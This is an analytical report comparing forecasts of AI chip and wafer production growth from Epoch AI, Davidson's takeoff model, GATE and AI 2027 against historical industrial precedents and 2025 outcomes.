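These are yearly rates at each moment, not totals for the year. They apply after wake-up, while spending is still below the model's cap of 10% of world output. They combine medians from different simulations, so there may be no single simulation that follows this path.

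Until two years before full automation, chip production grows at rates that solar manufacturers have roughly matched. In the final year before full automation, it more than triples, because the economy nearly triples and chip spending rises with it. The model does not limit how fast fabs can expand. If new capacity took two years to build, chip production one year before full automation would be growing 1.46x a year, the rate set two years earlier, instead of 3.3x. With a four-year delay, it would be growing 1.31x.

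Davidson thinks the model's growth rates for the world economy are too high, because it assumes that companies put AI to work as soon as it is capable enough. He expects shorter delays in chip production than in businesses that serve the public, since chipmakers face fewer regulations and don't have to win over customers who distrust AI. These reasons support fast adoption of AI by fabs but don't show that new fabs would be built quickly.

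### The later update

An update to the model, posted on LessWrong, moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030 without any new evidence about fabs. It assumes that the effective compute of the largest training runs grows about 12x a year instead of 2.5x, based on Epoch AI's trends, and that AI systems from late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The first change alone moves full automation to late 2034, and both together move it to late 2028 in the central run.

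In that run, effective compute grows about ten-billion-fold in 2028 and 2029. Better algorithms contribute a factor of one million to ten million, and better hardware contributes a factor of about 10,000. Together, these account for essentially all of the growth, so having more chips adds very little.

The 10,000-fold hardware gain still depends on factories, because a better design doesn't improve chips that already exist. It also requires very large technical advances. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, cites an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology has room for a roughly 200-fold improvement in computation per unit of energy. Computation per dollar could improve more than that if chips also became much cheaper to make, but a 10,000-fold gain in two years would probably need a new kind of chip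 and new production lines.

The update's detailed scenarios use spreadsheets instead of the full model, leaving out most of its economic feedback. These scenarios slow the growth of computing power from 2025, because the cost of a frontier company's data centres would otherwise approach $1 trillion after 2030.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model is also of little help on chip production, because its user sets how fast the chip supply grows. Its results show what AI might do with a given supply of chips, so they are not evidence that AI could make the supply grow faster.

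### GATE: any growth rate, at a price

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has investors choose how much to spend on chips, AI research and everything else. More precisely, it has one imaginary planner who spends the world's money so as to maximise people's long-run wellbeing. The faster the planner expands the stock of computing power, the more each unit costs. If *x* is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock, then GATE's equation implies

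**cost per unit ÷ cost without friction = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)**

By default, *a* is 2 years and *χ* is 4. Adding as much computing power in a year as already exists (*x* = 1) therefore costs (3⁴ − 1)/8 = 10 times as much as it would without friction. GATE misleadingly says, when explaining these settings, that investing an amount equal to the existing stock in one year with *a* = 1 and *χ* = 2 wastes about 70% of the money. The equation gives a loss of about 27%.

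Epoch AI based *a* on a study of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent *χ* is closer to a guess. GATE uses 2 for ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and Epoch AI assumed that costs rise much more steeply for AI chips because their supply chain is hard to expand.

The next table shows what different growth rates would cost at the start of the simulation. It assumes that the stock can perform 10²⁸ operations a year, which is GATE's default for running AI systems, and that 30% of it wears out each year.

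| Growth of the stock | Cost per unit, compared with no friction | Yearly spending needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (replacement only) | 2.3x | $7 billion |
| 1.25x a year | 4.0x | $21 billion |
| 2x a year | 9.9x | $98 billion |
| 2.7x a year | 16x | $200 billion |
| 4x a year | 27x | $460 billion |
| 10x a year | 71x | $1.9 trillion |

GATE starts with spending of $200 billion a year, so the stock initially grows 2.7x a year. That growth rate depends heavily on the size of the stock. Epoch AI also cites an estimate of 10²⁹ operations a year for all the world's computing power, and assumes only a tenth of it is available for AI. With that larger stock, $200 billion buys growth of only 1.24x.

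The equation has no maximum growth rate and no waiting time. Spending 10% of world output would make the smaller stock grow at a rate of more than 50x a year, but a real buyer would still have to wait for cleanrooms and EUV machines. GATE represents the time needed to build a fab as a higher price, which is reasonable for modest changes in spending but not for sudden, very large ones.

GATE's default costs also look too high for the recent past. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which by GATE's equation would cost about 18 times the frictionless price, a figure GATE takes from the sale price of an H100. Buyers in 2025 paid far less than 18 times that price, partly because chipmakers could reallocate wafers from other products. The default costs may become more realistic once few wafers are left to reallocate.

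After automation, GATE keeps the same values of *a* and *χ*. AI makes the world richer, so the planner can spend more, and research makes chips better. But AI never makes fabs easier to build, even when it can do every job in the economy. With an exponent of 4, doubling an already high growth rate takes about 16 times as much spending for a given stock. Extra spending therefore buys less in GATE than in Davidson's model, but GATE places no limit on growth given enough spending.

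Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, wrote that its parameters were very different from what he thought likely. Users can change them, so GATE is better for finding out what an assumption implies than for deciding which assumption is right.

### Could factories double every year?

The most aggressive claims about physical production rest on a feedback loop. Forethought describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better software, designing better chips, and using robots to build more chips. In the third, AI makes up for the shortage of engineers and managers in an expanding industry, and robots do the construction and maintenance. The industry invests its output in more factories and robots, which then produce still more.

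Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 300,000-fold before running out of energy on Earth, because AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about 100-fold and solar power could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would allow another billionfold increase. These figures are limits on the industry's size, not growth forecasts. A 300,000-fold expansion takes 18 years if production doubles every year, and 57 years if it grows 25% a year.

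How fast the loop runs depends on how long factories take to produce their own equivalent. GATE's defaults give a rough estimate for the whole economy. In them, the world has about $450 trillion of capital, produces $105 trillion a year, and loses 6.5% of its capital to wear each year. If people invested everything they produced, the capital stock would grow by about 17% a year (105/450 − 0.065) and double in about four years. Doubling every year is therefore impossible at today's productivity.

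AI would have to get far more out of the same buildings and machines. In his summary, Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold before a shortage of physical equipment stopped further gains. If output rose sixfold and the world invested half of it, nearly twice today's share, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 63.5% a year and double in 1.1 years.

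A yearly doubling is arithmetically possible, but it depends on a number that Davidson calls a "wild guess". The full report gives about 4x instead of 6x, which lengthens the doubling time to 1.7 years.

This calculation also assumes that new factories start producing as soon as the money is spent. If they take *L* years to build, the growth rate *g* is the solution of

**g + 0.065 = 0.7 × e^(−gL)**

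The 0.7 is today's ratio of output to capital, multiplied by six and then by one half.

| Time to build new capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9x | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 1.5x | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 1.4x | 2.2 years |
| 4 years | 1.25x | 3.1 years |

A two-year delay makes the doubling time twice as long. Delays matter more here than when outside investors pay for new fabs, because existing factories have to make the equipment for new ones, and factories still under construction can't contribute. For the loop to double every year with a four-year delay, each existing factory must invest 16 times as much as it would with no delay, ignoring wear.

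### Robots and converted factories

*AI 2027* describes a version of this loop in which superintelligent AI directs a rapid build-out of robots, and it cites the conversion of civilian factories in the Second World War as a precedent. The comparison is somewhat reasonable for robots. Car factories already make motors, frames and wiring, so superintelligent managers might convert them faster than Ford converted to making bombers.

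Other industries' factories can't be converted in the same way to make advanced chips, because no other industry owns EUV machines. Robots could build cleanrooms sooner and perhaps help ASML's suppliers expand. A robot economy could still double several times while chip output grows much more slowly, and the robots and the AI that directs them also need chips.

### Work that takes calendar time

An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States guesses that even AGI would raise growth in advanced chip capacity only from 14% to about 17–18% a year. He assumes an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Over two to three years, he expects it to raise the growth of total chip capacity from 7% a year to 8.4–9.1%, which is also a 20–30% increase in the growth rate. At these rates, the world would have about 8–11% more advanced capacity after three years than without AGI.

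He accepts that AI could do the engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster, but argues that engineering isn't what limits fabs. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of process steps. To reduce the number of faulty chips, engineers change the process, run more wafers, look for defects and try again, which has usually taken one to two years at the leading edge. AI could analyse each batch almost instantly, but the next batch would still take months. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and assembling and installing an EUV machine takes seven to nine months.

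Simulation can't yet replace these trials. A change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and some defects appear only when a fab runs at full volume. The engineer also doubts that robots would help much. Machines already do nearly all the work of making wafers in advanced fabs, apart from maintenance and repair, and new technicians can learn the work in two months to two years. He is more optimistic about staffing than Negele and colleagues, who expected skilled people to be scarce.

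He bases his account of the obstacles on direct experience and is 70–80% confident in it, but he calls the 20–30% figure a guess and does not base it on a model. The figure also covers only two to three years, about as long as it takes to build a single fab. Most of the fabs that will be running by then are already under construction, so even a large increase in building speed would barely have an effect in that time. His estimate therefore does not cover what AGI could do over ten years.

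### How far AI could shorten the wait

The strongest evidence against his forecast comes from ASML, which makes about 65 EUV machines a year. He treats that output as very hard to raise, and says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML get it above 200 within two years. ASML may expand to about 110 a year by 2028, which is far short of 200 but would be a 1.7x increase in two years without AGI.

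AI might also increase the output of existing fabs. Davidson expects that, years before AGI, AI will be able to raise their throughput and speed up the construction of new ones. Higher throughput would help sooner because it requires no construction. It is unclear how much throughput could rise. If EUV machines run at less than half their specified speed, closing part of that gap could raise output considerably, but only once. If they run slowly because advanced chips need a stronger light dose, AI would first have to find a way to print those chips with less light.

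AI could also speed up trial and error by reducing the number of runs needed. If each run takes three months, four runs in a row take a year. An AI that tests many changes in parallel, or learns more from each wafer, might need only two runs, which would halve the time even if the chemistry is no faster. Fabs would have to use some of their production capacity for test wafers, though, and nobody has shown that AI can reduce the number of runs by that much at a leading-edge fab.

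The least certain reply is that superhuman AI would invent alternatives to today's methods, such as a way to print chips without EUV. This may well be physically possible, but the models contain no evidence about how long it would take. A new process would also need its own machines, suppliers and trial runs before it could add to output.

Some steps of the feedback loop are much better supported than others. AI's contribution of skilled labour is the most plausible, because AI already does a growing share of engineering and research. Solar manufacturers have shown that a large industry can expand its factories 1.45x a year when investors pay for it. The sixfold rise in output from existing equipment is a guess, and no industry as complex as chipmaking has ever relied mainly on robots to build its factories and machines.

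A fast takeoff is possible even if fabs take a long time to build. Davidson puts the chance of at least a temporary software-only singularity at about 65%. If that happens, superintelligence could arrive before AI has had time to build a single fab. If limited computing power for experiments holds software research back instead, AI progress would slow to the pace at which factories can supply new chips.

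## Which assumptions lie outside every precedent?

Most of the growth rates that forecasters assume through 2030 have some precedent. Their assumptions about wafers are close to the chip industry's record, or at least within what solar manufacturers have achieved. The exceptions are AI chip output that doubles every year until 2030, training compute that keeps growing 4x a year after the leading labs have run out of other companies' chips to take over, and the fastest growth in models of an automated economy.

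A precedent matches an assumption if production grew by at least the same factor within the same number of years. For example, growth of 1.3x a year for six years is 4.8x in total, and TSMC's CoWoS packaging grew that much in two years. Growth from almost nothing doesn't count, because it can match any rate.

In the table, "within" means the same quantity has grown this fast before. "Matched elsewhere" means another industry, a war economy or a much smaller producer has grown this fast. "Above" means no recorded growth rate found so far is as high.

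| Forecast | What grows | Growth per year (in total) | Years | Starting size | Closest precedent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading-edge wafers | 1.05–1.2x (1.3–3x) | 2024–2030 | 2.2 million a year | 3 nm and 5 nm output, 1.5x in 2025 | Within |
| Epoch AI, 27% case | TSMC's total wafer capacity | 1.27x (4.2x) | 2024–2030 | 16.5 million a year | Solar factories, 6.4x in five years | Matched elsewhere |
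| *Situational Awareness* | TSMC's total wafer capacity | 1.32x (5.3x) | 2024–2030 | 16.5 million a year | Solar factories, 6.4x in five years | Matched elsewhere |
| Epoch AI, low end | AI chip dies | 1.3x (4.8x) | 2024–2030 | 2 million H100s | CoWoS capacity, 4.8x in two years | Within |
| Epoch AI, middle | AI chip dies | 1.6x (17x) | 2024–2030 | 2 million H100s | Solar panels, 17x in five years | Matched elsewhere |
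| Epoch AI, high end | AI chip dies | 2x (64x) | 2024–2030 | 2 million H100s | US airframes, 45x in four years | Above |
| Dean, to 2027 | AI chip area | 1.65x (4.5x) | 2024–2027 | 5.5 million H100-sized chips | CoWoS capacity, 4.8x in two years | Within |
| Dean, to 2027 | Leading-edge wafers | 1.15x (1.5x) | 2024–2027 | About 2.5 million a year | 3 nm and 5 nm output, 1.5x in 2025 | Within |
| Dean, after 2027 | Leading-edge wafers, once AI's share stops rising | 1.25x (2x in three years) | Not stated | 3–5 million a year | Solar factories, 1.45x a year | Matched elsewhere |
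| *AI in 2030* | Stock of AI computing power | 2.3x (64x) | 2025–2030 | 20 million H100e | AI computing power sold per year, about 90x from 2022 to 2026 | Matched elsewhere |
| Europe 2031 | AI chips added per year, in gigawatts | 1.15x (2x) | 2026–2031 | 36 GW | The same quantity, about 2.1x in 2025 | Within |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | FLOP in the largest training run | 4x (4,100x) | 2024–2030 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The same quantity, 4–5x a year since 2010 | Within |
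| The same trend, once labs run out of room | Wafers used for AI | 2.5–3x (16–27x in three years) | From about 2029 | Millions a year | US aircraft factories, 12x in four years | Above |
| Full Takeoff Model, until two years before full automation | Chip production | 1.25x, rising to 1.6x | Several | Not fixed | Solar factories, 1.45x a year | Matched elsewhere |
| Full Takeoff Model, one year before full automation | Chip production | 3.3x | One | Not fixed | US aircraft factories, 1.9x a year | Above |
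| GATE, at the start | Stock of AI computing power | 2.7x | One | 10²⁸ FLOP a year | The same quantity, 3x in 2025 | Within |
| Robot feedback loop | Factories and robots | 2x (32x in five years) | Five or more | The world's factories | US aircraft factories, 12x in four years | Above |

### Wafers

Epoch AI's range of 5% to 20% annual growth for leading-edge wafers is mostly within the record. At 20% a year, output triples in six years, which total wafer capacity has never come close to doing. But Epoch AI later estimated that output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose from 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. If so, fabs can triple their 2024 output by 2030 by growing 14% a year from 2025, the rate SEMI forecasts for advanced processes. If price rises inflated the estimate and output grew 30% in 2025, they need to grow 18% a year.

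The 27% case covers all of TSMC's wafers, including those on older processes. TSMC's capacity would have to quadruple in six years after taking nine years to double. Converting old lines to newer processes wouldn't help, because it adds no wafers.

Solar manufacturers expanded faster than 27% a year, but they measure capacity in watts, and each watt needed less silicon every year. Measured in silicon, their capacity grew roughly 30% a year for five years, just above the 27% case and just below the 32% in *Situational Awareness*. Wafers also became thinner, so wafer area grew somewhat faster than silicon use and may have reached 32% a year.

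### AI chips

Growth of 30% a year in the output of AI chip dies, the low end of Epoch AI's range, is well within the historical record. At 60% a year, output grows 17-fold in six years. Solar panel output grew that much in five years, starting from 2.1 GW. At 100% a year, chip output grows 64-fold in the same six years, which is more than American aircraft production grew before it started to fall in 1944.

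Dean assumed for *AI 2027* that the silicon area of AI chips would grow 1.65x a year. That rate would be far above the record for wafer capacity, but AI chip area could also grow through new packaging lines and wafers diverted from other products.

Dean's assumed growth of 1.25x a year after 2027 would be harder to sustain, even though it looks more cautious. While AI's share of wafers is rising, 15% annual growth in wafer output is enough. Once that share stops rising, wafer output has to grow 25% a year. Leading-edge output may have grown faster than that in 2025, but partly because idle lines came back into use or prices rose, and no published series shows growth of 25% a year for several years in a row.

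How soon this matters depends on which wafers AI chips can use. If AI uses 27% of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2027, its share would take another seven years to reach half at these rates. There is much less room for growth at 3 nm alone. SemiAnalysis expects AI to use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Taking every remaining wafer would then increase AI's 3 nm supply by only 16%, and at Dean's rates AI would use all of TSMC's 3 nm output by about 2029.

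Some of these wafers come from phone makers, whose sales have suffered from high memory prices. TSMC is also moving some steps of the 3 nm process to other fabs to increase its lines' output.

Revenue is a poor guide to how much room AI chips have left to grow at TSMC. Morgan (2026) reported in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* that AI chips brought in about a third of the company's revenue by mid-2026, but that figure covers all of TSMC's processes, including old ones that are of little use for AI chips.

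### Computing power

*AI in 2030* assumes that the stock of AI computing power grows 2.3x a year. That is slower than in 2025, when the stock tripled, but the growth now starts from a much larger base. Five years at 2.3x would take the stock from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 1.3 billion at the end of 2030. Factories would have to produce about 730 million H100e in 2030 alone, 56 times as many as in 2025.

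If computing power per unit of silicon improves 1.3x a year, the forecast growth would require about 5.7 million leading-edge wafers, 15 times as many as AI used in 2025. If wafer supply grows 15% a year, AI would need three quarters of it. AI probably can't get that large a share, so the forecast growth rate is much less certain than the historical record for computing power suggests.

Epoch AI's older forecast, that one developer could have 100 million H100e for training by 2030, is now easier to meet. It requires about 500 million H100e worldwide, since a single developer might have a fifth of them available for training. To reach that total from 2025, output would have to grow about 1.8x a year, and AI would use less than a quarter of leading-edge wafers in 2030.

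### Training compute at 4x a year

Training compute has grown for long enough at similar rates that six more years of 4x growth would have historical precedent. This growth would not necessarily require fabs to make many more chips, as long as labs can take a larger share of the world's supply.

The compute used in the largest training run can also stall while the chip supply grows. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no single training run had yet used more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power had meanwhile grown about 4.5x in a year, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents.

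On recent trends, the leading labs could be using nearly all of the world's AI chips by about 2029. After that, training compute can grow 4x a year only if the chip supply keeps up. If computing power per unit of silicon improves 1.35x a year and training runs get 1.2x longer each year, AI's wafer use has to grow 2.5x a year, or 3x if runs stop getting longer.

Fabs already run day and night, so most of the extra wafers would have to come from new capacity. The fairest wartime comparison is therefore with the floor space of American aircraft factories, which grew about 1.9x a year, rather than their output, which grew 2.6x.

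### After automation

Until two years before full automation, chip production in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model grows at rates that solar manufacturers have roughly matched. A year before full automation, it grows 3.3x a year. American aircraft output grew faster than that in 1941, at 3.7x, but the factories that made the aircraft did not. GATE allows any growth rate at a high enough price, so after its first year it has no fixed growth rate to compare with history.

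Factories that double every year would grow 16-fold in four years, which is not far above the 12-fold growth of aircraft factories during the war. The larger difference is that aircraft makers drew workers, machines and materials from the rest of the economy, while in the robot feedback loop the whole economy expands and has to make all the additional machines itself. The loop also has to continue for much longer than four years to have the effects its proponents describe.

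The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence against these claims than against a forecast for 2028, because these claims describe an economy in which AI does all the work, and no such economy has existed. History is a better guide to the steps that don't depend on labour, such as the months a wafer spends in a fab.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Chip output has so far met or exceeded the main forecasts:

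| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dean: world stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold |
| Dean: growth in computing power produced, 2025 | 2.2x | 2.7x |
| Dean: growth in AI chip area, 2025 | 1.6x | 1.5–2.2x |
| Dean: world stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 50 million if current growth continues |
| Epoch AI: yearly growth in AI chip dies | 1.3–2x | 1.5–2.2x in 2025 |
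| Epoch AI: yearly growth in computing power produced | 1.9–2.9x | 2.7x in 2025 |
| Epoch AI: yearly growth in leading-edge wafers | 1.05–1.2x | 1.3–1.5x in 2025 |

Dean's forecast of the 2025 stock was close partly because two errors offset each other. His figure for the end of 2024 was too high, at 8.5 million H100e when Epoch AI's figures imply about 7 million, and he then underestimated growth.

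Dean also defines an H100e slightly differently, multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, but Epoch AI notes that the choice of definition makes little difference for most chips.

New computing capacity was still growing about 2.5x a year in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, factories make about 32 million H100e in 2026, and the stock ends the year at around 52 million. Output then has to grow only 1.5x in 2027 for the stock to reach the 100 million that Dean forecast. If growth in 2026 is 2x instead, the stock still passes 40 million, but output has to grow about 2.1x in 2027.

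Spending has exceeded Dean's forecast by more than chip output has. He expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, while Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026. That is about two thirds more spending than Dean forecast, for about 30% more computing power. Some of the extra money pays for data centres that will open later, and some reflects higher prices.

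Whether Epoch AI's 2024 range for chip growth was right depends on what counts as a chip. The number of finished AI chips rose only about 1.3x in 2025, at the bottom of the range. But the range was for dies of a fixed size, and wafer use measures their growth better than the number of finished chips does.

Epoch AI's estimates of wafer use are all roughly 400,000 for 2025, but they vary from about 180,000 to 275,000 for 2024. Growth was about 120% if the lowest 2024 estimate is right, slightly above the top of the range, and about 45% if the highest is right, near the middle.

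Epoch AI's starting point was further off than its growth rate. It expected at most 2 million H100s in 2024, but all chip designers combined sold the equivalent of 5 million that year.

### Why 2025 says little about 2028

Suppose one forecaster expects leading-edge wafer output to grow 5% a year from 2024, and another expects 20%. They predict 2.6 million and 3 million wafers for 2025. AI chips needed about 0.38 million that year, so both correctly conclude that wafers won't limit AI in 2025. They predict 3.4 million and 7.5 million wafers for 2030. If AI's wafer use keeps growing 1.65x a year, it will need 4.6 million in 2030, which is more than all the wafers in the first forecast and about 60% of those in the second.

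Much of the growth in 2025 also came from sources that are running out, such as the rapid early expansion of packaging and the US designers' rising share of high-bandwidth memory.

When Dean published his forecast in April 2025, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had already announced $320 billion of spending for the year, and the fabs that would make the chips already existed, so much of the year's outcome was settled. The forecasts for 2028 and later depend on how quickly companies build new fabs, and growth in 2025 was hardly a test of that.

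### Without small industries or the war

Leaving out the Second World War doesn't change which assumptions have a precedent. Solar production matches the slower assumptions, and the faster ones exceed every precedent even when the war is included. The war would matter only if fabs were compared with aircraft output instead of aircraft factories, because the wafer production needed for 4x growth in training compute would then have a precedent lasting three or four years.

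Leaving out precedents that began much smaller than the forecast matters more. The next table removes those first, and then everything except large-scale chipmaking. CoWoS packaging stays in for Dean's forecast because the two start from similar sizes.

| Assumption | All precedents | Without small starts | Large-scale chipmaking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers, 1.05–1.2x to 2030 | Within | Within | Within |
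| AI chip area, 1.65x to 2027 | Within | Within | Within |
| TSMC's total capacity, 1.27x to 2030 | Matched elsewhere | Matched elsewhere | Above |
| Leading-edge wafers, 1.25x once AI's share stops rising | Matched elsewhere | Matched elsewhere | Above |
| Full Takeoff Model, until two years before full automation | Matched elsewhere | Matched elsewhere | Above |
| AI chip dies, 1.6x to 2030 | Matched elsewhere | Above | Above |
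| Stock of AI computing power, 2.3x to 2030 | Matched elsewhere | Above | Above |

The three assumptions that change only in the last column depend on a single precedent, solar factories since 2019. That precedent doesn't show that chipmakers could expand as fast with the same money, because no machine in a solar factory is as hard to make as an EUV machine. Under ASML's current plans, the number of EUV machines grows only 20–25% a year until 2030. That would be roughly enough for the 1.25x case, but not for the 1.6x a year that Davidson's model eventually reaches, unless each machine also processes more wafers.
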